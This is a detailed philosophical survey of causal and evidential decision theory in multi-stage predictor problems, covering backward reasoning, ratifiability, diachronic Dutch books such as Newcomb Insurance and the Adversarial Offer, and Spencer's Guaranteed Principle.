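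Schwarz describes a case in which two later acts are ratifiable. An agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and a predictor has foreseen both decisions. If the predictor foresaw the agent pressing only the first button, pressing neither pays $15 and anything else pays $12. After any other prediction, pressing both pays $10 and anything else pays nothing. Once the agent has pressed the first button, it can stably expect either to press the second, for $10, or to leave it alone, for $12. A permissive version of CDT allows either act. A version that selects the best ratifiable act requires the agent to leave the second button alone. Backward reasoning doesn't determine which version of CDT to use, so a solver has to pick one before starting.

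### Updating on an act or on a whole policy

Everitt and colleagues generalize backward reasoning to any finite number of stages. They start with an AI agent that may run on a computer inside the world it acts on, where a predictor might read its source code. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation, which carries some utility. A hidden state can influence acts and observations, and any event can influence later ones. The agent has a probability model of all this, including its own future acts. A policy specifies the agent's next act after every possible history, and the policy's value is the total utility expected over a fixed lifetime.

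Let h be the history so far, e the next observation and u(e) its utility, and let π stand for the acts that the policy prescribes from then on. The three theories assign these values to the next act a:

- EDT, updating on the next act: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- EDT, updating on the policy: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- CDT: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

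The sums run over possible observations, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy. Writing do(a) means that the agent treats its act as an outside intervention, so the act doesn't change the agent's credence in the hidden state. All three theories require a time-consistent policy, one that prescribes the best act at every history by the theory's own values. This rules out plans that the agent would abandon partway through.

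It also blocks a trick. If a policy is evidence, an agent might try to make rain unlikely by planning to act wildly out of character whenever it rains. But if it did rain, the agent would usually have no reason to carry out the plan, so the policy isn't time-consistent.

The two versions of EDT coincide when only one choice is left. They also coincide if the agent is certain what it would do at every later point, because learning its policy then tells it nothing new. Everitt and colleagues rule out such certainty by giving every act a positive probability, since an agent can't condition on an act with probability zero. For CDT, they prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone, because interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state and later interventions can't affect earlier observations.

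In their parasite example, the two versions of EDT lead to different choices about seeing a doctor. Half of the agents are infected. Seeing the doctor removes the parasite but lowers utility by 4, untreated illness lowers it by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2. Infected agents pet with probability 0.8, and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Both versions of EDT recommend not petting, because an agent that meets a kitten and leaves it alone has only a 1 in 21 chance of being infected. Skipping the doctor is worth about −4.3 to an agent that updates on its next act and about −3.5 to one that updates on its policy. Seeing the doctor is worth −4 to both, so only the first agent goes.

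This disagreement depends more on the details of the model than the story suggests. In the model, an agent that meets no kitten must still perform an idle second act, and it performs the planned one with probability one half. Conditioning on the policy therefore halves the weight of the histories without a kitten, and in all of those the agent is infected. If the agent were certain to perform the planned act when it met no kitten, the policy value of skipping the doctor would fall to about −5.1, and both agents would go to the doctor. If the agent instead conditioned on what it would do on meeting a kitten, its chance of infection would be 0.2 and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. Conditioning in this last way fits the intended explanation better than the published formula does.

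In another example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. At an accuracy of 0.99, with an even prior chance of a full box, the values in dollars are:

| Policy | EDT, next act | EDT, policy | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box whatever is there | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both whatever is there | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
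| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Once an agent has seen what is inside, it will take both boxes, because doing so is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one. It would therefore not keep to a policy of looking and then taking one box, even though that policy has the same value as not looking and taking one box. For this reason, both versions of EDT recommend not looking. CDT is indifferent, because the agent will take both boxes whether or not it looks.

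Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, CDT does badly in the Newcomb examples and EDT does badly in the parasite examples, and they conclude that neither is the final answer. A two-boxer would reject the standard because, as she argues in the original problem, the causal agent had worse options.

None of these examples shows how their definition of CDT values a second stage when the first act is itself evidence about the hidden state. Choosing to look into the box, for instance, leaves the chance that it is full at one half until the agent sees inside. In the sale, the first act is strong evidence of what the opaque box contains. Their formula values the second stage with the credences the agent will have by then, so it assigns $990,000 to taking one box and $501,000 to taking both, whatever the agent's prior credence. It recommends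 one-boxing even without a buyer, provided that the opaque box pays out one step after the choice, in which case the values are $990,000 and $11,000.

No causal theorist should accept that a late payment is a reason to take one box. The proof that CDT has a single extension covers only the next observation, and it doesn't settle which credences the agent should use to value later ones. If the agent uses C(k) for the payoffs, and C(k | a) only to predict the later act, the causal recommendation stays the same however long the agent waits for its money.

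## When the later offer is a bet on the prediction

Buying the sealed opaque box gets the agent its contents, whereas a bet on the prediction pays out according to whether the agent's first choice matched the prediction. The first choice can therefore affect the value of the bet even when it doesn't affect the money in the boxes. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, devised problems of this kind to show that causal agents choose series of acts that they know are worse than other available series. In some versions, they are certain to lose money.

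### Newcomb Insurance

In Newcomb Insurance, from Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor predicted one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After taking one box or both, and before anyone opens the opaque one, the agent must bet on whether the predictor foresaw its choice. If it bets on the predictor, it wins $25 if the prediction was right and loses $75 if it was wrong. If it bets against the predictor, it wins $75 if the prediction was wrong and loses $25 if it was right. The agent knows all this from the start and is almost certain that the prediction is right. The totals are:

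| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against the predictor | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet against the predictor | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor's accuracy is a, betting on the predictor is worth $100 × a − $75, and betting against is worth $75 − $100 × a. Betting on the predictor is better whenever a is above 0.75. At 0.9, it gains $15 on average, while betting against loses $15. EDT and CDT agree about this stage. The first choice has already been made, so the bet can't affect whether the prediction matched it. If the predictor made no prediction about the bet, the agent's choice of bet isn't evidence about the match either.

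An agent that reasons backward already knows how it will bet when it chooses between one-boxing and two-boxing, so it compares only the two rows in which it bets on the predictor. Let c be its credence that the opaque box holds the $100. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $200 × c − $75, and two-boxing is worth $25 whatever the box contains. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing if c is above 0.5 and two-boxing if it is below. Without the bet, a causal agent would be indifferent, because the transparent box is empty. EDT's recommendation does not depend on c. At an accuracy of 0.99, EDT values one-boxing at $123 and two-boxing at $25, so it recommends one-boxing.

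CDT might recommend either of two series of choices, and another series dominates each of them. Taking both boxes and betting against the predictor pays $50 more than taking one box and betting on the predictor, whatever the prediction was. Taking one box and betting against the predictor pays $75 for certain, compared with $25 for taking both and betting on the predictor. A myopic causal agent is indifferent between the boxes and then bets on the predictor, so it also makes one of the dominated series of choices.

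### From one choice to a series

Ahmed uses the example to attack the dominance argument for two-boxing. He thinks the argument rests on a could-have-done-better principle, which says that it is irrational to choose an option if you know that, given your situation, it makes you worse off than some alternative you can identify. The sequential could-have-done-better principle applies the same test to a whole series of choices.

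According to Weirich's (2015) review *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which shares its title with Ahmed's book, Ahmed assumes that any theory that adopts the principle for single choices must also adopt it for series. Causal agents in Newcomb Insurance violate the principle for series, so Ahmed concludes that nothing motivates it for single choices either. That would take away two-boxers' simplest argument.

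An evidential agent also picks a dominated series, since it takes one box and bets on the predictor. But evidentialists never accepted the principle for single choices, and one-boxing in the original problem already violates it. They can also point out that, at an accuracy of 0.99, the dominating series of taking both boxes and betting against the predictor loses $23 on average, while taking one box and betting on the predictor gains $123. So the example is a problem only for someone who accepts the principle for single choices, and only if the principle extends to series.

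Weirich denies that it does, because an agent controls a series of choices only indirectly. He would therefore assess a series by assessing the individual choices in it. Schwarz gives much the same reply in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, using an example with two prisoners. Schwarz also points out that each dominated series in the table differs in both acts from the series that dominates it, which makes the reply more convincing.

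Suppose the agent takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and wins $125. With the same prediction, it would have won $25 by changing only its first choice, $75 by changing only its bet, and $175 by changing both. Now suppose the agent takes both boxes, the predictor foresaw this, and the agent again bets that the predictor was right. It gets $25. With the same prediction, taking one box instead would have cost it $75, and betting against the predictor would have cost it $25. In both cases, the agent could not have done better by changing only one of its two choices.

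If an agent who has taken one box had taken both, it would still have bet on the predictor and ended up with $25. It may seem that the agent should regret taking one box, because with both boxes it could now bet against the predictor and collect $175, but Schwarz considers this a loose way of talking.

If the agent could make both choices at once, it would control the whole row, and it could no longer dismiss the dominating series as unavailable. The advice can therefore depend on whether there is a gap between the choices, even if nothing happens in that gap. An agent already sure of its first choice learns nothing about the boxes by making it. Schwarz admits that this dependence on the gap looks strange, but argues that the agent's control really is different in the two cases.

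### Which first choices are stable

With an almost perfect predictor, both first choices in Newcomb Insurance are ratifiable. Schwarz counts perfect indecision as a third stable state:

- The agent decides on one box. It expects $125 and believes that taking both would have brought $25.
- The agent decides on both boxes. It expects $25 and believes that taking only one would have cost it $75.
- The agent remains perfectly undecided, giving each act a credence of 0.5. It expects $75.

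Remaining undecided is worth an average of $75 whether or not the predictor can foresee the agent's final act, but the best bet is different. If the predictor can foresee only that the agent will be undecided, its prediction is a guess, and the agent should bet against it at 3:1. The $75 is then the average over both acts and both predictions. If the predictor also foresees the final act, the agent should bet on the predictor, which gives the agent an even chance of ending up with $125 or $25.

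Schwarz favors a version of CDT that selects the best stable state, which here is one-boxing. His causal agent therefore behaves like an evidential agent in this problem, although Schwarz defends its first choice by what that choice causes. A permissive version also allows two-boxing, which guarantees $25.

If the agent chooses both acts together, it can't settle on any series. The only stable state is indecision between the two series in which it bets against the predictor or, if the predictor can foresee how indecision will end, between the two dominated series in which it bets on the predictor. Schwarz explains that a dominating series is hard to choose because taking both boxes and betting against the predictor has the highest causal expected value only for an agent that expects to take one box. Once the agent starts to carry out this series, it can no longer expect that.

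Schwarz concedes that his preferred version of CDT violates the sequential principle and that, if the agent may toss a coin that the predictor can't foresee, the theory recommends a plan that the agent wouldn't carry out. He doesn't count this as a flaw.

### A certain loss of $15

A dominated series of choices can still make money, as in Newcomb Insurance, where a two-boxer leaves with $25. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer changes the amounts so that two-boxing leads to a certain loss, and calls this version Ahmed's Insurance. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor predicted one-boxing, and a $50 debt if it predicted two-boxing. The bets are the same as before.

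| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet against the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet against the predictor | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.9 whichever act the agent chooses. The agent will then bet on the predictor. Let c be the agent's credence that the opaque box holds $50 rather than a debt. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $200 × c − $125 and two-boxing is worth −$15, so the agent should two-box if c is below 0.55. If c is 0.5, one-boxing is worth −$25, so the agent takes both boxes and loses $15 for certain, although taking one box and betting against the predictor would have guaranteed a gain of $25.

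A causal agent could easily have credences in this range. If the predictor is 90% accurate, c is above 0.55 only if the agent's credence that it will take one box is above 0.5625. An agent that expects to take both boxes will have a much lower c.

An evidential agent avoids the certain loss but also passes up the certain gain of $25. At an accuracy of 0.9, it prefers to take one box and bet on the predictor, which has an expected value of $55 (a 90% chance of winning $75 and a 10% chance of losing $125). This series of choices is dominated by another that yields $60 more in each state, but it does far better on average.

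The different versions of CDT disagree about this problem too. Given that the agent will bet on the predictor, both first choices are ratifiable. At an accuracy of 0.9, an agent confident of one-boxing values one-boxing at $55, and an agent confident of two-boxing values it at −$105. A theory that selects the best stable state therefore recommends one box, as does a theory that uses EDT to choose between ratifiable acts. Theories that add up the rows recommend both boxes, because the row for two-boxing totals −$30 and the row for one-boxing totals −$50. On Joyce's version, the outcome depends on the agent's initial credences. The certain loss is therefore a problem for only some forms of CDT.

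Spencer says that an agent is diachronically exploited if one available series of choices guarantees some amount and the agent takes a series that guarantees less. The two-boxer here is exploited in this way, but Spencer doesn't consider it irrational. He follows Ahmed in treating the problem as a game between the agent's earlier self, which chooses the boxes, and its later self, which chooses the bet. In the next table, the earlier self has credence 0.5 in each state, and the later self has updated on the first choice with an accuracy of 0.9. Each cell gives the series' expected value in dollars, first by the earlier self's credences and then by the later self's.

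| | Later self bets on the predictor | Later self bets against the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes one box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Earlier self takes both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other self does, the earlier self does $10 better by taking both boxes, and the later self does $30 better by betting on the predictor. Together these choices lose $15, while the opposite pair would have brought $25 by either self's reckoning. Spencer says that both choices seem rational to him, as they will to many proponents of CDT. He does not use the example against CDT, although he thinks the theory is false on other grounds (it violates what he calls the Guaranteed Principle, about which decisions an agent should prefer to face).

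With other credences, the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma. But Spencer finds that if the earlier self's credence in the debt is above 0.45, the sure-loss series is still the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither self would change alone. Below 0.45, the only equilibrium is taking one box and betting on the predictor.

### When both selves want the same total

The earlier and later selves want the same sum of money and value each series of choices by what it would add to that sum. They disagree only because they have different credences about what is in the box. Prisoners in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, want different things, since each cares about his own sentence.

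Those credences are less independent than the game suggests. Before choosing, the earlier self already believes that the opaque box holds $50 with probability 0.9 if it takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. The later self learns which box or boxes it took and applies the same conditional credences. If the earlier self used them as well, the two selves would assign every series the same value:

| | Bet on the predictor | Bet against the predictor |
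|---|---|---|
| One box | $55 | $25 |
| Both boxes | −$15 | −$45 |

Both selves would want to take one box and bet on the predictor. They conflict only because CDT lets the later self use evidence that the earlier self may not use. Ahmed blames this feature of CDT for the guaranteed losses.

The reply based on control also works when the selves agree. Suppose the agent starts out confident that it will take both boxes, and so has credence 0.1 that the opaque box holds $50. Taking both boxes doesn't change that credence, so both selves value the four series the same. They rate one box with a bet against the predictor at $25, both boxes with a bet on the predictor at −$15, both boxes with a bet against it at −$45, and one box with a bet on it at −$105. They agree about the money, the odds and the best series, but they still lose $15 by taking both boxes and betting on the predictor.

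This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If the earlier self could rely on the later self to bet against the predictor, it would take one box. But it believes that if it took one box, the later self would become confident that the box was full and bet on the predictor. By the earlier self's current credences, that would cost $105. The later self can't secure the $25 either, because the agent has already taken both boxes. Each act is still best given the other, so Spencer and Schwarz's reply works here too.

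But this defense works only if CDT is right about how to value the earlier act. An evidentialist can accept that an agent controls just one act at a time and still object that the earlier self valued its act wrongly. The comparison with two prisoners also helps less in this version. It makes the loss familiar because the prisoners have competing interests, but here a single agent wants the same thing throughout and still misses the series of acts it ranks highest at both stages, so the causal theorist has to defend that result directly.

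### Psycho Insurance

Ahmed's second problem starts from a choice that is already unstable. An agent may press a button. Pressing costs $1 if the predictor predicted that the agent would press, and pays $1 if it predicted that the agent wouldn't. After choosing, the agent may bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. The problem's name recalls Andy Egan's case of a button that kills all psychopaths and that only a psychopath would press.

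| | Pressing predicted | Not pressing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Press, bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

As in Newcomb Insurance, the bet is worth taking if the agent's credence that the prediction is right is above 0.75. Without the bet, neither first choice would be ratifiable, since an agent confident of making either choice would prefer the other. The bet pays enough for a correct prediction to make both choices ratifiable. Let p be the agent's credence that the predictor predicted pressing. Given that the agent will bet, pressing is worth −$0.50 and not pressing is worth $0.50 − $2 × p. CDT therefore recommends pressing if p is above 0.5.

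An agent that presses and bets is certain to lose $0.50, though it could have avoided any loss by doing nothing at either stage. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book, meaning a series of transactions at different times that is certain to lose money. If p is below 0.5, the agent doesn't press, and it usually wins $0.50. But pressing without betting would have paid $0.50 more whatever the prediction was, so that series still dominates the agent's choices. Weirich stresses this violation of dominance in his account of the problem. He replies that causal theorists can refuse to apply dominance to a series, especially if the earlier acts are evidence about the states that determine the value of the later ones.

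An evidential agent doesn't press, because at an accuracy of 0.9 it expects to gain $0.30 by not pressing and betting, while pressing and betting is sure to lose $0.50.

In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz asks whether the certain loss depends on p at the start of deliberation or at the end. Suppose p is 0.7 at the start. If the agent becomes convinced that it shouldn't press, it will also become convinced that the predictor foresaw this, and p will fall. With an almost perfect predictor, pressing is worth −$0.50 to an agent that has settled on pressing, not pressing is worth $0.50 to an agent that has settled on not pressing, and perfect indecision is worth $0. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT selects the best of these, so an agent that follows it never presses. Permissive CDT appears to allow the agent to settle on pressing.

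Schwarz argues that even the permissive agent may avoid a loss. Backward reasoning assumes that if an agent confident of pressing didn't press, it would still trust the predictor and take the bet, for an expected result near −$1.50. But the agent might keep believing that the predictor had predicted pressing. It would then think the prediction was wrong and refuse the bet, leaving it with $0. That is better than losing $0.50, so pressing wouldn't be stable.

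The same uncertainty arises in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who is confident that the opaque box is empty may ask what she would have believed if she had taken only that box. Schwarz thinks it defensible to say that she would have knowingly taken an empty box. He supports this with the example of an agent for whom finding out that she was confidently wrong would be worth $2,000. If taking only the opaque box would have convinced her that it was full, she would have opened it, found it empty, and gained something she values at $2,000. Taking both boxes for the extra $1,000 would then no longer be rational.

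If Schwarz is right about this, his own solution also faces a problem. An agent confident of not pressing expects $0.50. If it pressed while still believing that the predictor had predicted not pressing, it would refuse the bet and expect $1. Not pressing is then unstable too, and the agent is in the same position as without the bet. Ahmed's Insurance changes in the same way. A confident two-boxer that took one box while still expecting a debt would bet against the predictor and get $25 instead of losing $15. But a confident one-boxer would also do better by taking both boxes and betting against the predictor. The certain losses therefore arise only if the agent believes it would still trust the predictor after the act it isn't going to choose.

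### Buying and reselling a bet on one's own act

Ahmed's problems involve one bet, whereas in those of the researcher Abram Demski the agent makes a bet and then reverses it at a loss. *Dutch-Booking CDT* gives his first version, in which Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in, and the agent must choose whether to stay in one or run to the other. A causal agent gives itself an even chance of staying or running, and while deciding it believes that either act has an even chance of saving it. Along with the act, it may buy a side bet that costs 1 unit of value and pays 3 if it survives. By causal reasoning the bet has an expected payoff of 1.5, so the agent buys it.

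After the agent acts, but before it learns anything else, a bookmaker offers it 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now treats its act as ordinary evidence and expects to die, so it accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out if it lives, and neither is owed if it dies. Either way, the agent has paid 1 and received 0.5.

The bookmaker makes the later offer whether or not the agent bought the side bet. This matters because an agent that reasons backward will foresee accepting the offer. If it will promise to pay 3 on survival either way, owning the side bet still adds 0.5 to its causal expected value while it is deciding. The agent would rather stop itself from accepting the offer, but Demski assumes it can't.

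Demski takes the example to support a general constraint that an agent's causal expectation of the outcome should equal its evidential expectation for every act to which it gives a credence above zero. A reader objected that the argument might not extend beyond this unstable case. In the reader's example, an agent slightly prefers the left path to the right, and would probably go right only if a cosmic ray interfered with it. A side bet large enough to make the agent choose the right path would also remove the link between going right and the ray, since going right would then be the sensible choice.

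Demski responds by moving the first bet to before the decision and making the stakes tiny. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. The agent first pays a millionth of a unit for a claim to 2 units if it goes right and a ray has struck. While deciding to go left, it accepts a tenth of a millionth of a unit for agreeing to pay 2 units in that same event, and ends up nine-tenths of a millionth poorer. But these trades don't clearly distinguish CDT from EDT. An evidential agent that chose the left path could make both of them, because learning that it goes left also rules out the event in which it would owe the 2 units.

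Newcomb's problem separates the theories better. In a constructed example with the usual boxes and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.99, a causal agent gives itself a 0.1 chance of taking only the opaque box. A bookmaker sells it a ticket that is void if it takes both boxes. If it takes only the opaque box, the ticket pays $10 if the box is full and costs $10 if it is empty. Before deciding, the agent treats its later choice as evidence about the prediction, so it values the ticket at 0.1 × (0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $10), or $0.98, and pays $0.50 for it.

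When the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers $0.25 to anyone who will take the other side of the same bet, whether or not they have a ticket. If the agent takes both boxes, the bet is void and it keeps the $0.25. If it considers taking one box, its credence in a full box under CDT is still 0.108, as it is for every act it evaluates, so it values the ticket at −$7.84 and is again willing to take the other side. Whichever boxes it takes, it loses $0.25 overall on the trades, although it could have refused both.

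An evidential agent that took one box would keep the ticket, because it would expect the ticket to bring in $9.80. It could lose money on a ticket about an act it didn't perform, but it would expect to profit if it did perform that act. The bookmaker has no trade here that would lose the agent money whatever the agent chooses.

The agent's loss depends on the order and terms of the offers. If the bookmaker only offered to buy tickets back, a causal agent that reasoned backward would value a ticket at just $0.25 and refuse to pay $0.50. The bets must also be small enough not to change the agent's choice of boxes. And the agent must give some credence to taking one box, but a causal agent that knows it always follows CDT will give it none. Demski acknowledges that the possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less probable. With a credence of 0.001 in one-boxing, the agent would pay less than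 a cent for the ticket, and with a credence of zero it would pay nothing.

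## When the first choice is whether to face the predictor at all

In Ahmed's problems, the agent makes its choice and then bets on the prediction. In other problems, the agent first decides whether to face the predictor at all, and it may pay or accept less money to stay away. The second stage is awkward for CDT because whichever option a causal agent expects to choose there, it then prefers another.

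### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, wanted a problem in which a causal agent gives away money it could have kept by walking away. Newcomb's problem doesn't work for this, because a causal agent that expects the opaque box to be empty would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play.

In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two opaque boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them believe that her prediction has an accuracy of 0.75, and he has no coin or other device whose result she can't foresee. After subtracting the price, the payoffs are:

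| | B1 predicted | B2 predicted | No purchase predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, he finds $3 in it only if the seller was wrong. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so EDT recommends buying neither.

CDT uses the credences he has before taking his own choice into account. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his credences that she predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. B1 holds money unless she predicted B1, so his credence that it does is p0 + p2. For B2 it is p0 + p1. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1, these two credences add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is one half or more. The expected value of that box is at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, which is $0.50 more than its $1 price, so CDT recommends buying it.

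Once he has paid, the buyer treats his purchase as ordinary evidence about what the box contains. Like the seller, he now gives the box a 25% chance of holding $3 and values it at $0.75, as he could have foreseen before paying.

The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance, which is 50% because a causal buyer always takes one of the two boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if her accuracy is ½ + ε, she can make a profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2 / (1 − 2ε). At 51%, for example, she could use $2.02. A causal buyer would then value one of the boxes at a cent or more above its price, and the seller would expect to gain about a cent from the sale. The prospect of profit gives her a reason to stage this problem, whereas a causal theorist may dismiss Newcomb's problem on the grounds that nobody will ever stage it.

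### Paying to stay away

The buyer loses money here only on average, and the two theories calculate averages differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer, and he can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

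On Monday, the purchase is still a future act, so CDT takes into account its correlation with the prediction, as in Gallow's second vial case. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and that it will probably be empty. Facing Tuesday's offer has an expected value of −$0.25, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20 to avoid it. The buyer then loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

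This calculation requires a small change to the backward procedure, because the later act varies with the prediction. The agent has to average over later acts within each state:

W(a, k) = Σ C(b | a, k) × u(a, b, k)

The sum is over the later acts b. Suppose the buyer is sure that the seller predicted he would buy one of the two boxes, and that she is right 75% of the time whichever box she predicted. If she predicted B1, he buys B1 with probability 0.75 and loses $1, or buys B2 with probability 0.25 and gains $2. He loses $0.25 on average, and the same is true if she predicted B2.

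Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer can lose the $0.20 even if he doesn't use CDT on Monday. An evidential agent who knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. They also answer the objection that a bookmaker in a Dutch book shouldn't know more than the customer. An outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to the seller sealed, so the seller would know no more than the buyer.

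Causal theorists can often justify a change of plan between stages, as when the predictor's examination ends the agent's influence over the opaque box. But nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction, and the buyer gets no new evidence about it. The only change is that the purchase is now a present act instead of a future one. (Policy-CDT, which carries out the plan CDT would have chosen in advance, would refuse the Monday offer but would still buy a box if there were no earlier stage.)

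### Two Rooms

Spencer's case against CDT uses the Frustrater, the earlier problem with two opaque boxes and a $40 envelope:

| | A predicted | B predicted | Envelope predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells suggest a more realistic counterpart. A commuter can take a ferry or either of two highways, one slightly faster than the ferry and the other much slower. She thinks other commuters reason as she does, so the highway she chooses will probably be the slow one.

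An agent who follows CDT rejects the envelope when it is offered alongside the boxes, but takes it when it is offered first. In a version that Spencer and Wells mention, the agent must first take the envelope or permanently decline it, and chooses between A and B only after declining. A causal agent takes the envelope because it expects that whichever box it would pick later would be empty.

In Two Rooms, the agent chooses between Room 1, where it receives $35, and Room 2, where it faces the Frustrater and can still take the envelope. The predictor has already predicted what the agent would do in Room 2, and the agent knows all this. An evidential agent enters Room 2 and takes the envelope.

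A causal agent knows that it would leave the envelope and take a box. If it is sure that one box holds the whole $100, and the predictor's accuracy is a, then entering Room 2 is worth $100 × (1 − a), which is less than $35 whenever a is above 0.65. Spencer also gives an example in which the agent has credence 0.4 that A holds the $100, 0.4 that B does, and 0.2 that each holds $50. If one box holds everything, the agent has a 20% chance of picking it, so its expected payoff in that case is $20. Room 2 is then worth 0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50, or $26. In both cases, the agent chooses Room 1 and gets $35, although it could have taken the envelope in Room 2 and got $40.

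*Frustration and Delay* describes a related game show in which CDT advises a contestant to decline a free $1,000, which foreseeably leaves her $1,000 poorer.

### The Guaranteed Principle

In Spencer's terms, a decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it, and forces a sum if the agent knows that every option would yield it. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35, so a rational agent prefers Room 2.

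The motivation is that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. Suppose there were a third room that contained only the envelope. It would be better than Room 1, because $40 is more than $35. Room 2 adds two boxes that the agent can ignore, so it should be at least as good as the third room, and therefore better than Room 1.

Spencer restricts the principle to perfectly rational agents who expect to remain so. A person who knows that a brain lesion makes her choose one of the worst options in a certain kind of decision would be sensible to avoid such decisions, even if she has to give something up. But if CDT is true, a perfectly rational agent follows it and knows that she does, so a causal theorist can't treat the tendency to take a box in Room 2 as a defect like the lesion. Spencer therefore concludes that CDT is false. He thinks the disposition to take a box in Room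 2 is irrational, and this disposition is why the agent needs to stay out of that room. He doesn't criticise the choice of Room 1, since $35 is better than a box that is almost certainly empty.

He didn't draw this conclusion from the certain $15 loss in Ahmed's Insurance, which he explained as a conflict between an earlier and a later self. The same kind of table for Two Rooms shows no conflict. If the agent thinks A and B equally likely to hold the $100, the two selves assign these values in dollars:

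| | Later self would take A | Later self would take B | Later self would take the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self enters Room 1 | 35, 35 | 35, 35 | 35, 35 |
| Earlier self enters Room 2 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |

Both selves prefer every outcome in the second row to every outcome in the first, so Room 1 would serve neither self's interests. The causal agent avoids Room 2 because it will probably pick the empty box, and the table doesn't show this correlation between which box it picks and which box is empty.

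A small change to Ahmed's Insurance makes the contrast less clear. Suppose the host places the bet for anyone who takes both boxes, and always bets on the predictor. Taking both boxes then always loses $15, while taking one box still leads to a decision that guarantees $25. A causal agent with even credences still takes both, for the reasons Spencer accepted in the original problem, but now violates the Guaranteed Principle. To be consistent, Spencer would have to call this agent irrational or weaken the principle.

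### Could anyone predict a causal agent?

Causal theorists could reply that these problems can't arise because nobody could predict a causal agent well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only has to predict better than chance, and that people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

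Their stronger example is a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. The seller knows its source code, so she can run it and predict the purchase perfectly. Someone who insists that a causal agent must be unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, whatever it computes. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that unsatisfactory and want a decision theory that can advise predictable agents, including artificial ones. They add that any physical agent that chooses deterministically could, in principle, be predicted just as well using an exact copy.

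In 2026, Neal defended a version of the unpredictability reply for Newcomb Insurance. Neal argues that in any realistic case, a person reasoning by CDT would in effect randomise, even without intending to. The predictor would then not be very accurate, and prohibiting randomisation would amount to prohibiting CDT. Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. The argument is plausible there for a person who keeps switching between B1 and B2 until time runs out. But a program that switches in the same way will stop at a particular step, and anyone with its code can find out which box it will settle on.

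### The value of an unpredictable coin

Suppose the buyer does have a coin that the seller can't predict. At least one box always holds $3, so if he tosses the coin to decide which box to buy, he has at least an even chance of getting the $3. He therefore expects to gain at least $0.50.

But standard CDT doesn't require him to toss the coin. He values the toss at the average of what he thinks the two boxes are worth, which is never more than the value of the better box. He is indifferent to tossing only if he values the boxes equally, and Oesterheld and Conitzer note that he could then equally break the tie alphabetically. If the seller always adds a cent to B1, a tie may not arise.

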